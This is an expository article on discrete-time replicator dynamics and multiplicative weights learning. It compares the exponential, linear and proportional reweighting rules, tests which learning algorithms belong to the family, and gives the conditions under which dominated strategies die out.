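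The constant may depend on the opponent's move. *Compendium of Advances in Game Theory* (2025) notes that adding a constant to a column of the payoff table does not change the replicator equation, so theorists often simplify a table by setting some entries to zero. The exponential rule also allows this, since all of the player's actions gain the same amount in a given round, but the linear rule does not. Subtracting 2 from both payoffs against a cooperator turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game where cooperating always earns 0 and defecting always earns 1. From the half-and-half start with η = 1, the linear rule then takes cooperation to 0.333 instead of 0.400.

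Whether this is a defect depends on what the payoffs mean. If they count offspring, zero has a definite meaning, and a species with ten extra offspring per head evolves more slowly in response to the same payoff differences. In economics, payoffs usually represent preferences, and adding a constant to all of them leaves the preferences unchanged. A linear learner's behavior would then depend on an arbitrary choice of zero.

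### Changing the scale

Multiplying every payoff by a positive number λ has the same effect on both rules as multiplying η by λ, because payoffs enter only through the product ηu. In the replicator equation, the same change affects only the speed of the motion. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) confirms this numerically for a population with four repeated-game strategies, including tit-for-tat and always defecting. Across payoff scales from 0.01 to 1,000, the direction of motion at each of 2,000 random population states agreed to within rounding error.

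Discrete steps do not have this property, because faster motion means a longer jump before the next update. A step size of 0.1 with payoffs of 100 and 200 has the same effect as a step size of 10 with payoffs of 1 and 2. The linear rule then takes cooperation from one half to 0.344 in one round, and the exponential rule almost eliminates it. A step size is therefore hard to interpret unless the range of payoffs is also given. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, a survey by Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), assumes costs between −1 and 1 and a step size of at most one half for the linear rule.

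The proportional rule depends only on the ratios of payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by the same positive number has no effect, but adding a constant to every payoff does. The opposite is true of the exponential rule.

| | Add c to every payoff | Multiply every payoff by λ |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | No change | Same paths, λ times as fast |
| Exponential rule | No change | η becomes λη |
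| Linear rule | η becomes η/(1 + ηc) | η becomes λη |
| Proportional rule | Becomes the linear rule with η = 1/c | No change |

### Negative payoffs

The exponential rule works for any payoff, since exp(ηu) is always positive. The linear rule requires 1 + ηu to be positive, so η must be smaller than 1 divided by the largest possible loss. In the hawk–dove game, two hawks that meet get −1 each on average, so for a population made up almost entirely of hawks, the linear rule is valid only if η is below 1. In the birth model, this limit means that a type cannot lose more than all of its members in one generation.

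The linear rule takes a smaller step than the exponential rule when payoffs are positive, but a larger one when they are negative, because 1 + ηu then falls towards zero faster than exp(ηu). Suppose two equally likely actions earn −0.8 and 0, and η = 1. The linear rule multiplies their probabilities by 0.2 and 1, which leaves the worse action with a probability of 0.167 after normalisation. The exponential rule multiplies them by 0.449 and 1, which leaves it with 0.310.

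### Two rules under one name

The term "multiplicative weights" can refer to either rule. In their 2012 survey, Arora and colleagues reserve the term for the linear rule and call the exponential one "Hedge". In an earlier version, they used it for an exponential rule and mentioned the linear form only in a remark. Freund and Schapire titled their 1999 article on their exponential algorithm *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights*.

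A single author can also change terminology between papers. In *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games*, Avramopoulos (2014) uses "multiplicative weights" for Hedge and "discrete-time replicator dynamic" for the linear rule, which he obtains by replacing each exponential with its linear approximation. In *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights*, Avramopoulos (2016) uses both names for the linear rule, so the formula identifies the rule more reliably than the name does.

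The notation causes a further difficulty, because computer scientists often work with costs instead of payoffs. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, set two versions side by side. One multiplies the probability of an action by 1 − ε × cost and the other by (1 − ε) to the power of the cost. They remark that the literature makes little distinction between the two. If payoff is the negative of cost, the first is the linear rule with η = ε. The second is exponential, since

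(1 − ε)^cost = exp(−η × cost), with η = ln(1/(1 − ε))

*Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) uses a rule that raises a parameter β between 0 and 1 to the power of the loss, which is the same formula with β = 1 − ε. A β close to 1 therefore means slow learning.

The two versions are confused partly because they are identical when every cost is 0 or 1. An action with cost 0 keeps its weight, and an action with cost 1 has its weight multiplied by 1 − ε. Early work on prediction often used such costs, with a cost of 1 for each mistake. In games, the cost of an action is usually an average over the opponent's mixed strategy, so fractional costs are common. With ε = 0.5 and a cost of 0.5, the linear multiplier is 0.75 and the exponential one is 0.707.

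Large exponential steps can also look small when written in terms of ε. For small values, ε is nearly the same as η, so ε = 0.1 corresponds to an exponential step size of 0.105. But ε = 0.5 corresponds to 0.69 and ε = 0.9 to 2.3. In one example, Palaiopanos and colleagues use ε = 1 − e^(−10), which looks moderate beside costs between 0 and 1. This is a step size of about 1 in their linear version but 10 in their exponential version.

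The linear rule gives different results depending on whether outcomes are expressed as costs or payoffs. Converting a cost into a payoff of 1 minus the cost adds a constant of 1, which has no effect on an exponential learner. But a linear learner with η = 0.5 multiplies the weights of actions with costs of 1 and 0 by 0.5 and 1 in the cost form, and by 1 and 1.5 in the payoff form. If the two actions start with equal probabilities, the probability of the worse one falls to 0.333 in the cost form and 0.400 in the payoff form.

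## Which learning rules belong to the family and which do not

Many learning algorithms have a known link to replicator dynamics. Some are discrete replicator rules under another name, while others resemble one only when the steps are small. The equation for ratios of probabilities distinguishes the two cases.

### The test

A rule belongs to the family if one increasing function g exists such that, in every round and for every pair of actions in use,

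ln(new x_i / new x_j) − ln(x_i / x_j) = g(u_i) − g(u_j)

The reweighting function is then f(u) = exp(g(u)). The ratios determine the probabilities because the probabilities sum to one. An action with probability zero must also stay at zero.

In a discrete replicator rule, the change in the ratio of the probabilities of actions i and j depends only on what the two actions earn in the current round. A rule does not belong to the family if this change also depends on the current probabilities, the average payoff, earlier payoffs, the round number or the action the player chose. A quick check is to give two actions the same payoff. A discrete replicator rule then leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, while several well-known rules do not.

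### Exact members

Hedge is the exponential rule, so it belongs to the family with g(u) = ηu. Polynomial weights, an algorithm from online learning, is the linear rule in cost form, with g(u) = ln(1 + ηu).

Mirror descent methods follow the gradient but penalise moving away from the current point. Entropic mirror descent uses relative entropy as the penalty. For a learner choosing a mixed strategy, each step solves the single-round problem from the previous section, which gives the exponential rule. If the step size η_t varies from round to round, ln(x_i/x_j) changes by η_t(u_i − u_j) in round t, so each round is still a discrete replicator update, but no single g applies to every round.

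Policy gradient methods come from reinforcement learning, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. With a softmax policy and only one state, the natural policy gradient gives the exponential rule. The learner keeps a score y_i for each action and adjusts the scores to raise the average payoff ū, whose derivative with respect to y_i is x_i(u_i − ū). The same change in scores moves the probabilities by different amounts at different policies, and the natural policy gradient corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. For a softmax, this matrix has x_i(1 − x_i) on the diagonal and −x_i x_j elsewhere. Multiplying it by the list of payoff differences u_i − ū gives the ordinary gradient, so the natural gradient is u_i − ū, up to a constant added to every score, which has no effect on the softmax. Each score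 therefore changes by η(u_i − ū). The average cancels in the difference between two scores, so ln(x_i/x_j) changes by η(u_i − u_j), as in the exponential rule.

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, built NeuRD, an algorithm based on this update in which a neural network produces the scores. They prove that NeuRD is identical to Hedge if there is one state, each action has its own score, and the learner observes the payoff of every action. In a game with many decision points, such as poker, the match holds separately at each point if every action there has its own score, with payoffs weighted by the probability that chance and the other players' moves lead there. When a network computes the scores, the match is usually not exact, because adjusting the score of one action also shifts the others.

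Bayes' rule is also an exact member of the family, with f(u_i) as the likelihood of hypothesis i. Suppose two forecasters seem equally reliable, and one gives rain a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.4. After a rainy day, Bayes' rule assigns the first forecaster a probability of 2/3. This update is the proportional rule if the forecasters' payoffs are 0.8 and 0.4, and the exponential rule with η = 1 if their payoffs are the logarithms of those numbers.

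### Imitating more successful players

Pairwise proportional imitation is the copying process that Hofbauer and Sigmund link to the replicator equation, in which individuals switch to a better action with a probability proportional to the gain. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos derive the discrete update from these switches. Write [a]₊ for a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. An individual using i meets a user of j with probability x_j and switches at the rate [u_j − u_i]₊. Over a period of length η, the flows into and out of action i are

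in: η x_i Σ_j x_j [u_i − u_j]₊

out: η x_i Σ_j x_j [u_j − u_i]₊

For each j, at most one of the two brackets is positive, and the first minus the second is always u_i − u_j. The net flow is therefore η x_i Σ_j x_j (u_i − u_j), which equals η x_i (u_i − ū), so

new x_i = x_i [1 + η(u_i − ū)]

The rule that multiplies each action's share by 1 + η(u − ū), where u is the action's payoff and ū is the share-weighted average payoff, is Euler's method for the replicator equation with step length η. It is not a discrete replicator rule, because the growth in the ratio of two actions' shares depends on ū as well as on their own payoffs. Suppose A, B and C earn 1, 2 and 3 and η = 0.3. With shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 1.7, and the ratio of C to A grows by a factor of 1.39/0.79, or 1.76. With shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the average is 2.3 and the factor is 1.21/0.61, or 1.98. A discrete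 replicator rule would give f(3)/f(1) in both cases, where f is a fixed function of payoff.

The multiplier can also be written as (1 − ηū)(1 + η′u_i), where η′ = η/(1 − ηū). As long as ηū is below 1, imitation is therefore a linear rule whose step size rises and falls with the average payoff. If the average never changes, imitation passes the test. In rock-paper-scissors within a single population, for example, every win is someone else's loss, so the average is always zero and imitation is the same as the linear rule.

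The imitation rule also has an upper limit on its step size η, which the linear rule does not have when payoffs are positive. If an action earns less than the average by more than 1/η, imitation would give it a negative share. Even below this limit, large steps can produce chaos in games where the linear rule converges.

### Learning only from the action taken

The rules so far need the payoff of every action, including those the player did not take. Cross's learning rule, the version of the Bush–Mosteller model that Börgers and Sarin studied, needs only the payoff r that the player receives. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, write it with a step size. If the player takes action a,

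new x_a = x_a + ηr(1 − x_a)

new x_i = x_i − ηr x_i, for every other action i

Cross's learning rule is not a discrete replicator update in any single round. It multiplies the probability of every action not taken by 1 − ηr, where η is the step size and r is the payoff received, so the ratio between two of these probabilities stays the same even if one action would have earned far more. It multiplies the probability of the action taken, x_a, by 1 + ηr(1 − x_a)/x_a, which depends on x_a itself.

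Averaged over the player's random choice, the new probability of i is x_i[1 + η(u_i − ū)]. This is the formula for pairwise proportional imitation, so Cross's rule is not an exact member even on average. It approaches the replicator equation as η shrinks, but *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) limits this result to a fixed, finite time. Over longer periods, chance can determine the outcome. For example, if two actions always pay 1, both have probability 0.5, and η = 0.1, the replicator equation keeps both probabilities at 0.5. Under Cross's rule, the first action's probability moves to 0.55 or 0.45 and keeps changing. The average change is zero, but the steps become small only near 0 or 1, so the player ends up committed to one action by chance.

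Sampling has a similar effect on players who do see every payoff, if they respond to the opponent's actual moves instead of the opponent's mixed strategy. Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2011), in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, simulated two exponential learners in the hawk–dove game. Both started by playing hawk with probability 0.1 and updated every N rounds using the average payoffs over those rounds. From this start, the replicator equation takes both probabilities to one half. The simulated players first moved towards one half, then drifted apart until one always played hawk and the other always played dove. The time this took grew only with the logarithm of N, so larger samples delayed the split without preventing it.

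EXP3, short for exponential weights for exploration and exploitation, corrects for the missing payoffs by estimating them. If the learner takes action a, which has probability x_a, and receives payoff r, the estimate is r/x_a for a and 0 for every other action. The learner then applies the exponential rule to these estimates. The estimate for a is r/x_a with probability x_a and 0 otherwise, so it averages to r. The expected change in ln(x_i/x_j) is therefore η(u_i − u_j), as the test requires, but the actual change in a given round depends on x_a. If the learner takes an action with probability 0.01 and receives a payoff of 1, the estimate is 100. With η = 0.1, the action's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.996 in one round.

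Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, reduce these jumps by adding a constant to x_a in the denominator, up to a maximum of 1. With a constant of 0.1, the estimate of 100 becomes 9.1. This biases the estimate, whose average for this action is now 0.09 instead of 1. Morrill and colleagues scale payoffs to be zero or negative, so in their version the bias makes rarely chosen actions look better than they are, which encourages exploration.

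### Plain softmax policy gradient

Without the natural correction, policy gradient changes each score by ηx_i(u_i − ū), so

change in ln(x_i/x_j) = η [x_i(u_i − ū) − x_j(u_j − ū)]

The rule fails the test because of the factors x_i and x_j. With two actions, the change is 2ηx_1x_2(u_1 − u_2). This is half the change under the exponential rule when both actions have probability one half, and about one fiftieth of it when one has probability 0.01. An unlikely action therefore recovers very slowly after it becomes the best one.

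The extra factors can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities 0.49, 0.01 and 0.50 and earn 1, 3 and 2. The average payoff is 1.52. B's score rises by 0.015η and C's by 0.24η, so C gains on B even though B earns more, which cannot happen with any increasing g.

Hennes and colleagues compared Hedge with policy gradient in matching pennies, where one player wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 otherwise. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner saw the payoffs of both actions. They measured regret, the difference between the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight and what the learner earned. Hedge's regret stayed almost constant as the game got longer. Policy gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even with the best step size for each length, and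 in proportion to the number of rounds when they added a third action that always lost. By the time the opponent switched, tails had a very low probability, so policy gradient raised its score slowly.

In a one-state problem, natural policy gradient with a softmax policy is the reinforcement-learning counterpart of multiplicative weights. The plain gradient is not, although Garrido-Merchán lists softmax policy gradient as the counterpart. Hennes and colleagues prove a weaker link between the plain gradient and the replicator equation. If the learner uses the result of one Euler step of the replicator equation as a target and then moves the scores one gradient step towards it, the result is the plain policy gradient update. The gradient step introduces the extra factor x_i.

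Policy gradient's factor x_a also helps when the learner sees only the payoff of the action taken. The estimate r/x_a can be very large, but plain policy gradient multiplies it by x_a, which cancels the division. Morrill and colleagues point out that NeuRD lacks this cancellation, so its updates vary more. They compared the two methods on two single-agent tasks. When the agent had to catch falling balls, NeuRD was clearly less reliable without the added constant in the denominator, and with the largest constant it did nearly as well as policy gradient. When the agent had to balance a pole, policy gradient did substantially better. An exact member of the family is therefore not always the better choice, particularly if the environment does not change and the learner sees few payoffs.

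### Memory loss

Boltzmann Q-learning keeps an estimate Q_i of each action's payoff. Each round, the estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards the latest payoff, and the learner chooses actions using a softmax of Q_i/τ, where the temperature τ sets the amount of randomness. If all estimates update at once,

ln(new x_i / new x_j) = (1 − α) ln(x_i / x_j) + (α/τ)(u_i − u_j)

The second term is what the exponential rule would give with η = α/τ. The factor 1 − α makes the rule fail the test, because it shrinks the existing log-ratio in every round. If two actions earn the same, their probabilities move closer together. A payoff from k rounds ago has weight (1 − α)^k relative to a current one, so with α = 0.1, a payoff from 20 rounds ago has about 12% of the weight.

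This changes where learning stops. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so the log-ratio of defection to cooperation settles at 1/τ. With τ = 0.5, the player still cooperates 11.9% of the time, whereas every discrete replicator rule would drive cooperation to zero.

Standard Q-learning fails the test for a second reason, which is that it updates only the estimate for the action taken. According to Garrido-Merchán, if the learner updates every estimate at once, the continuous-time limit is the replicator equation plus a term that pushes towards equal probabilities. For the standard version, this formula is only approximate. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same kind of term by adding a reward for entropy to entropic mirror descent. Its learners multiply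 the exponential rule's weight for each action by a power of that action's current probability. This pulls the log-ratio of any two actions' probabilities towards zero at a constant proportional rate. If the reward for entropy is zero, the update is the exponential rule.

Experience-weighted attraction, a model by the economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho of how people learn in experimental games, has the same structure. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) uses a version with memory loss α, which can be written as

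new x_i ∝ x_i^(1−α) exp(ηu_i)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and rescaling the values to sum to 1 gives the probabilities. According to the paper, α = 0 corresponds to replicator dynamics. In discrete rounds, the rule at α = 0 matches the exponential rule, and any positive α fails the test. The full model has more parameters and can also give less weight to the payoffs of actions not taken. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* lists simple reinforcement learning, fictitious play and best reply among the model's special cases.

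Memory loss can also arise from a changing step size. Follow-the-regularised-leader is the general name for the learners, described in the previous section, that maximise total payoff minus a penalty. Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in Nonatomic Games, Part I*, multiply the whole total by a step size η_n that may change over time. With the entropy penalty,

change in ln(x_i/x_j) = η_n(u_i − u_j) − (1 − η_n/η_{n−1}) ln(x_i/x_j)

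If η_n is constant, the second term vanishes and the rule is exponential. If η_n falls, each new step size also shrinks the effect of all earlier payoffs, like memory loss with α = 1 − η_n/η_{n−1}. Suppose η_n = 1/√n and one action leads another by 20 in total payoff after 100 rounds. The leading action is then e² ≈ 7.39 times as likely to be played as the other. If both earn the same in round 101, this ratio falls to 7.32. Entropic mirror descent is identical to this rule when the step size is fixed, but with the same falling steps it would leave the ratio unchanged in round 101, because it applies each step size only to that round's payoffs.

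### Responses to earlier rounds

Optimistic multiplicative weights uses the last round's payoffs to predict the next ones. Writing u_i′ for the payoff of i in the previous round,

new x_i ∝ x_i exp(η(2u_i − u_i′))

If two actions earn the same now but one earned 1 more in the previous round, the log of its probability relative to the other's falls by η. The update therefore depends on the earlier payoff, so the rule fails the test. The correction can make play settle in zero-sum games where the exponential rule spirals outwards.

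Best response gives probability 1 to the action with the highest current payoff, whatever its probability was before. Every other action drops to zero in one round and can return with probability 1 in the next. Fictitious play does the same, but responds to the average of the opponent's past strategies. Fictitious play is a limiting case of the exponential rule. In a two-player game, an action's total payoff so far is the number of rounds times its payoff against the opponent's average strategy, so fictitious play chooses the action with the highest total. An exponential learner that starts from equal probabilities and uses a very large η puts almost all its probability on that action, but no finite η gives exactly fictitious play.

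Smoothed fictitious play uses a softmax of the average payoffs instead of choosing the best action. Hadikhanloo and colleagues show that, when members of a population meet at random, this rule is follow-the-regularised-leader with a step size proportional to 1/n in round n. The memory loss in that round is 1/n, so it shrinks over time but never reaches zero.

Regret matching, by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, tracks a regret for each action, which is the sum of u_i − ū over past rounds. The probability of each action is proportional to its regret if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose the regrets of three actions are 2, 1 and −1, so the probabilities are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If the actions then earn 1, 1 and 4, the average payoff is 1 and the regrets become 2, 1 and 2. The third action's probability rises from 0 to 0.4, which no discrete replicator rule allows. Regret matching is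 one of the polynomially weighted forecasters, which use powers of positive regret. Polynomial weights, despite the similar name, is a different algorithm and passes the test.

### Rules that bring back unused actions

Models of evolution often add mutation. If a fraction μ of each generation takes one of the n actions at random, then

new x_i = (1 − μ) x_i f(u_i) / Σ_j x_j f(u_j) + μ/n

The rule fails the test because the term μ/n adds the same amount to the probability of every action, common or rare. With two actions and μ = 0.01, neither probability can fall below 0.005. The original EXP3 mixes in a small uniform probability in the same way so that the learner keeps trying every action.

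Unused actions can also return without mutation if individuals consider actions that nobody around them uses. In the imitation protocol, the factor x_j appears because an individual must meet a user of j before copying j. Removing this factor gives the Smith dynamic, in which individuals compare their action directly with every alternative. The Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic instead moves individuals towards every action that earns more than average. If everyone cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, both dynamics with a step of 0.1 produce 10% defectors in the first round, while a discrete replicator rule never leaves this state.

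These dynamics are harder to learn from sampled payoffs. Under Cross's rule, each update is proportional to the payoff received, so random variation in payoffs averages out. The other two use only positive payoff differences, and averaging the positive parts of noisy differences does not give the positive part of the average difference. Zhang and colleagues therefore store recent payoffs and average them before each update.

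Projected gradient adds ηu_i to each probability and then moves to the nearest mixed strategy. As long as every action keeps a positive probability, each x_i changes by η times the difference between u_i and the unweighted average payoff of all actions. For example, if three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 earn 2, 2 and 0, and η = 0.03, the new probabilities are 0.62, 0.32 and 0.06. The first two actions earned the same payoff, but the ratio of their probabilities falls from 2 to 1.94 because the rule adds the same amount to each instead of multiplying each by the same factor.

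*Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2014) traces this difference to the penalty in follow-the-regularised-leader. The slope of the entropy penalty becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so every action keeps a positive probability. A penalty of half the sum of squared probabilities has a finite slope there and leads to projection instead of the softmax, so an action's probability can reach exactly zero and later become positive again.

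### Why a shared continuous-time limit is not enough

A rule approaches the replicator equation as the step size η shrinks if ln(x_i/x_j) changes by η(u_i − u_j) plus terms that shrink faster than η. Pairwise proportional imitation and optimistic multiplicative weights both meet this condition. Optimistic multiplicative weights does so because payoffs barely change between rounds when the steps are small, which keeps 2u_i − u_i′ close to u_i. But to belong to the family, a rule must pass the exact form of the test at the step size the player uses.

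The smaller terms matter because they can add up. Suppose two actions earn 1 and 0 in odd rounds and 0 and 1 in even rounds. Over each pair of rounds, a discrete replicator rule multiplies both probabilities by f(1) and f(0), in opposite orders, before normalizing, so both return exactly to their starting values. Under pairwise proportional imitation, the more common action gains slightly over each pair. The log of its probability ratio to the other action rises by about η²(2x − 1), where x is its probability. With η = 0.1, an action that starts at probability 0.6 reaches 0.9 after about 700 rounds, although both actions have earned the same in total.

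With η = 0.01, the same drift takes about 75,000 rounds. The convergence result still holds, because the drift over any fixed period of time shrinks to zero as η does. But a player who keeps playing with a fixed η will eventually see the drift. Similarly, the dynamics that lead to the replicator equation coincide in continuous time but have qualitatively different outcomes in discrete time (*The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons*, 2024).

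A rule can also belong to the family without having the replicator equation as its limit. The rule f(u) = exp(ηu³) belongs, but as η shrinks, it approaches dx_i/dt = x_i(u_i³ − the average of u³). Neither property therefore implies the other, and among the rules in the table, only the linear and exponential rules and their equivalents have both.

The formulas in the table give each action's weight before rescaling, unless they start with "new". In the last column, "limit" means that the rule or its average approaches the replicator equation for small steps.

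| Rule | Formula | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge (exponential rule) | x_i exp(ηu_i) | Member | g(u) = ηu; has the limit |
| Polynomial weights (linear rule) | x_i (1 + ηu_i) | Member | g(u) = ln(1 + ηu); has the limit |
| Entropic mirror descent, fixed step | x_i exp(ηu_i) | Member | Same as Hedge |
| Natural policy gradient, softmax, one state | new y_i = y_i + η(u_i − ū) | Member | ū cancels, leaving Hedge |
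| Bayes' rule | x_i × likelihood of the evidence under i | Member | f gives the likelihood |
| Pairwise proportional imitation | new x_i = x_i [1 + η(u_i − ū)] | Limit only | Multiplier depends on ū |
| Cross's learning rule | new x_a = x_a + ηr(1 − x_a); others x_i(1 − ηr) | Limit only | Depends on the action taken and on x_a |
| EXP3 | x_i exp(η × estimate of u_i) | Average log-ratio change only | Estimate depends on the action taken and on x_a |
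| Plain softmax policy gradient | new y_i = y_i + ηx_i(u_i − ū) | Outside | Change depends on x_i |
| Boltzmann Q-learning | x_i^(1−α) exp(αu_i/τ) | Outside | Existing log-ratios shrink |
| Experience-weighted attraction with memory loss | x_i^(1−α) exp(ηu_i) | Outside | Existing log-ratios shrink; Hedge if α = 0 |
| Entropic follow-the-regularised-leader, changing step | exp(η_n × total payoff of i) | Outside | New step size rescales past payoffs |
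| Optimistic multiplicative weights | x_i exp(η(2u_i − u_i′)) | Outside | Depends on the previous round; has the limit |
| Replicator with mutation | new x_i = (1 − μ) × replicator update + μ/n | Outside | Adds probability regardless of x_i |
| Best response | All probability on the highest u_i | Outside | Ignores x_i; unused actions return |
| Fictitious play | All probability on the best reply to average past play | Outside | Depends on past play; unused actions return |
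| Regret matching | Positive part of the sum of u_i − ū | Outside | Depends on past payoffs; unused actions return |
| Projected gradient | new x = valid strategy nearest to x + ηu | Outside | Adds instead of multiplying |
| Smith and Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics | Switching without the need to meet a user | Outside | Unused actions return |

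## How the reweighting function decides which strategies die out

An action dies out if its probability tends to zero as the rounds go on. The following results assume that every action starts with positive probability. Every discrete replicator rule eliminates an action that some other single action strictly dominates. If only a mixture of actions dominates it, the outcome depends on the reweighting function f. The proportional rule can let such an action take over completely, while the exponential rule always eliminates it.

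### Domination by a single action

Suppose action j strictly dominates action i. The gap u_j − u_i is a weighted average of the gaps against each of the opponent's pure actions. These are all positive, so u_j − u_i never falls below the smallest of them. Because f is increasing and the payoffs are bounded, ln f(u_j) − ln f(u_i) also stays above some positive number ε. The logarithmic form of the rule then gives, after n rounds,

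x_i / x_j ≤ (starting x_i / x_j) × exp(−εn)

The right side tends to zero and x_j cannot exceed 1, so x_i tends to zero. The argument holds for any opponent, including one who learns, follows a fixed pattern or plays at random.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns 2y and defecting earns 1 + 2y. Under the proportional rule, the ratio of cooperation to defection therefore falls by at least a third in every round. If the ratio starts at 1, it is at most 0.0003 after 20 rounds, compared with 0.135 under the exponential rule with η = 0.1. The choice of f here affects only how fast cooperation dies out.

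The same reasoning extends to actions that become dominated after others have died out. Suppose player 2 always earns 2 from Left and 1 from Right. Player 1 earns 2 from Up and 1 from Down against Left, but 1 from Up and 3 from Down against Right. At the start, neither of player 1's actions dominates the other. If both players use the proportional rule and player 2 starts with a 90% probability of Right, Down earns more than Up for the first five rounds. The odds of Right halve each round, so from the sixth round Up earns more, and its probability then rises toward 1.

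Nachbar (1990), in *"Evolutionary" selection dynamics in games*, studied a general class of dynamics that includes the replicator equation. He found that every dynamic in the class converges in games solvable by repeated elimination of dominated strategies. Viossat credits him with the result on single actions for all monotonic dynamics, and notes that Akin had proved it for the replicator equation in 1980.

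### Domination by a mixture

The table gives the payoffs of a player with three actions against an opponent who can play L or R.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 4 | 1 |
| M | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| B | 1 | 4 |

An equal mix of T and B earns 2.5 against either of the opponent's moves, so it strictly dominates M. Neither T nor B dominates M on its own, because each earns only 1 against one of those moves.

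When the opponent alternates between L and R, the proportional rule multiplies T's weight by 4 and then by 1, and B's weight by 1 and then by 4, so each grows by a factor of 4 every two rounds. It multiplies M's weight by 2.3 in both rounds, for a factor of 5.29. The ratio of M's weight to each of the others therefore grows by a factor of about 1.32 every two rounds, and M's share of the total weight approaches 1.

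The exponential rule multiplies the weights of T and B each by exp(4η) × exp(η) = exp(5η), and the weight of M by exp(4.6η). M therefore dies out whatever the step size η, which affects only how long this takes.

Under the linear rule, whether M dies out depends on the background fitness C. Over two rounds, T and B grow by a factor of (C + 4)(C + 1), and M grows by a factor of (C + 2.3)². The first factor minus the second is 0.4C − 1.29, so M dies out if C is above about 3.2 and takes over if C is below that. Equivalently, M dies out if the step size η is below 0.31.

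The next table shows the probability of M when all three actions start with equal probabilities.

| Rounds | Proportional rule | Linear rule, C = 10 (η = 0.1) | Exponential rule, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 20 | 0.891 | 0.295 | 0.251 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.171 | 0.063 |
| 500 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 0.000 |

Once M has taken over, the player earns 2.3 a round, although always playing T would have earned 2.5 on average.

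M wins under the proportional rule because the rule favors steady payoffs. Over many rounds, an action's growth depends on the geometric mean of its payoffs, which is 2 for T and B. M therefore beats them with any steady payoff above 2, even one below 2.5, where the mixture of T and B dominates it. M survives only if payoffs vary from round to round. If the opponent instead plays L and R with equal probability in every round, T and B have an expected payoff of 2.5, and M dies out under every increasing f.

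For this game, the threshold of 3.2 also holds against any other opponent. If the opponent plays L with probability y, T earns 1 + 3y and B earns 4 − 3y. These payoffs add up to 5, so the product of (C + T's payoff) and (C + B's payoff) is smallest when y is 0 or 1. So if C is high enough for M to die out against pure moves, M also dies out against mixed moves.

### The condition on ln f

The example generalizes to a rule that depends on whether ln f is convex, concave or linear. A function is convex if the average of its values at any two points is at least its value at their midpoint, concave if the average is at most that value, and linear if the two are always equal.

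Suppose a mixture p strictly dominates action i, so that Σ p_j u_j > u_i in every round. If ln f is increasing and convex, then

Σ p_j ln f(u_j) ≥ ln f(Σ p_j u_j) > ln f(u_i)

Convexity gives the first inequality, and domination gives the second. The quantity Σ p_j ln x_j − ln x_i therefore rises by at least a fixed positive amount each round, so it grows without limit. Since Σ p_j ln x_j is never positive, ln x_i must fall without limit, so action i dies out.

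If ln f is not convex, there are payoffs a and b for which the average of ln f(a) and ln f(b) is less than ln f at some payoff slightly below their midpoint. Viossat replaces 4 and 1 in the table above with a and b, and 2.3 with the slightly lower payoff. M then survives against an opponent who alternates. The convexity condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient.

The proportional rule fails the condition because the logarithm is concave. Making f steeper by taking a power of the payoff does not help, because ln(u³) = 3 ln u is also concave. With f(u) = u³, two rounds multiply T and B by 64 and M by 148, so M takes over faster than before.

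Extinction needs a separate definition for dominated mixed strategies, because the learner stores only the probabilities of single actions. Viossat counts a mixture as eliminated if the learner's probability for at least one of the actions it uses tends to zero. In the limit, the player can then no longer be playing that mixture, even as part of a larger one.

If M pays 2.7 in the example, it strictly dominates the equal mix of T and B. Over two rounds, the proportional rule multiplies M's weight by 7.29 and the weights of T and B by 4 each, so T and B die out. With f(u) = exp(u²), whose logarithm is strictly convex for positive payoffs, the factors over the same two rounds are exp(14.58) for M and exp(17) for T and B. M dies out, and T and B each return to a share of about one half after every two rounds, even though M dominates their equal mix.

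Viossat proves the complete set of conditions for discrete time, in a working paper that first circulated in 2011:

| Dominated strategy | Dominating strategy | Always dies out exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | Single action | ln f is increasing |
| Single action | Mixture | ln f is increasing and convex |
| Mixture | Single action | ln f is increasing and concave |
| Mixture | Mixture | ln f is increasing and linear |

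"Always" means in every game, against every opponent, and from every starting point where all actions are present. The last row holds only if ln f(u) is ηu plus a constant, which the rescaling removes. The exponential rule is therefore the only discrete replicator rule that eliminates every strictly dominated strategy. Under this rule, if p dominates q, Σ (p_i − q_i) ln x_i grows each round by η times p's payoff advantage over q.

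*Evolutionary dynamics and dominated strategies* (Viossat, 2015) compares these conditions with attitudes to risk. A person with a concave utility function prefers a sure payment to a gamble with the same average, and a concave ln f similarly favours M's steady payoff over the variable payoffs of T and B. A convex function has the opposite bias, and a linear one has none.

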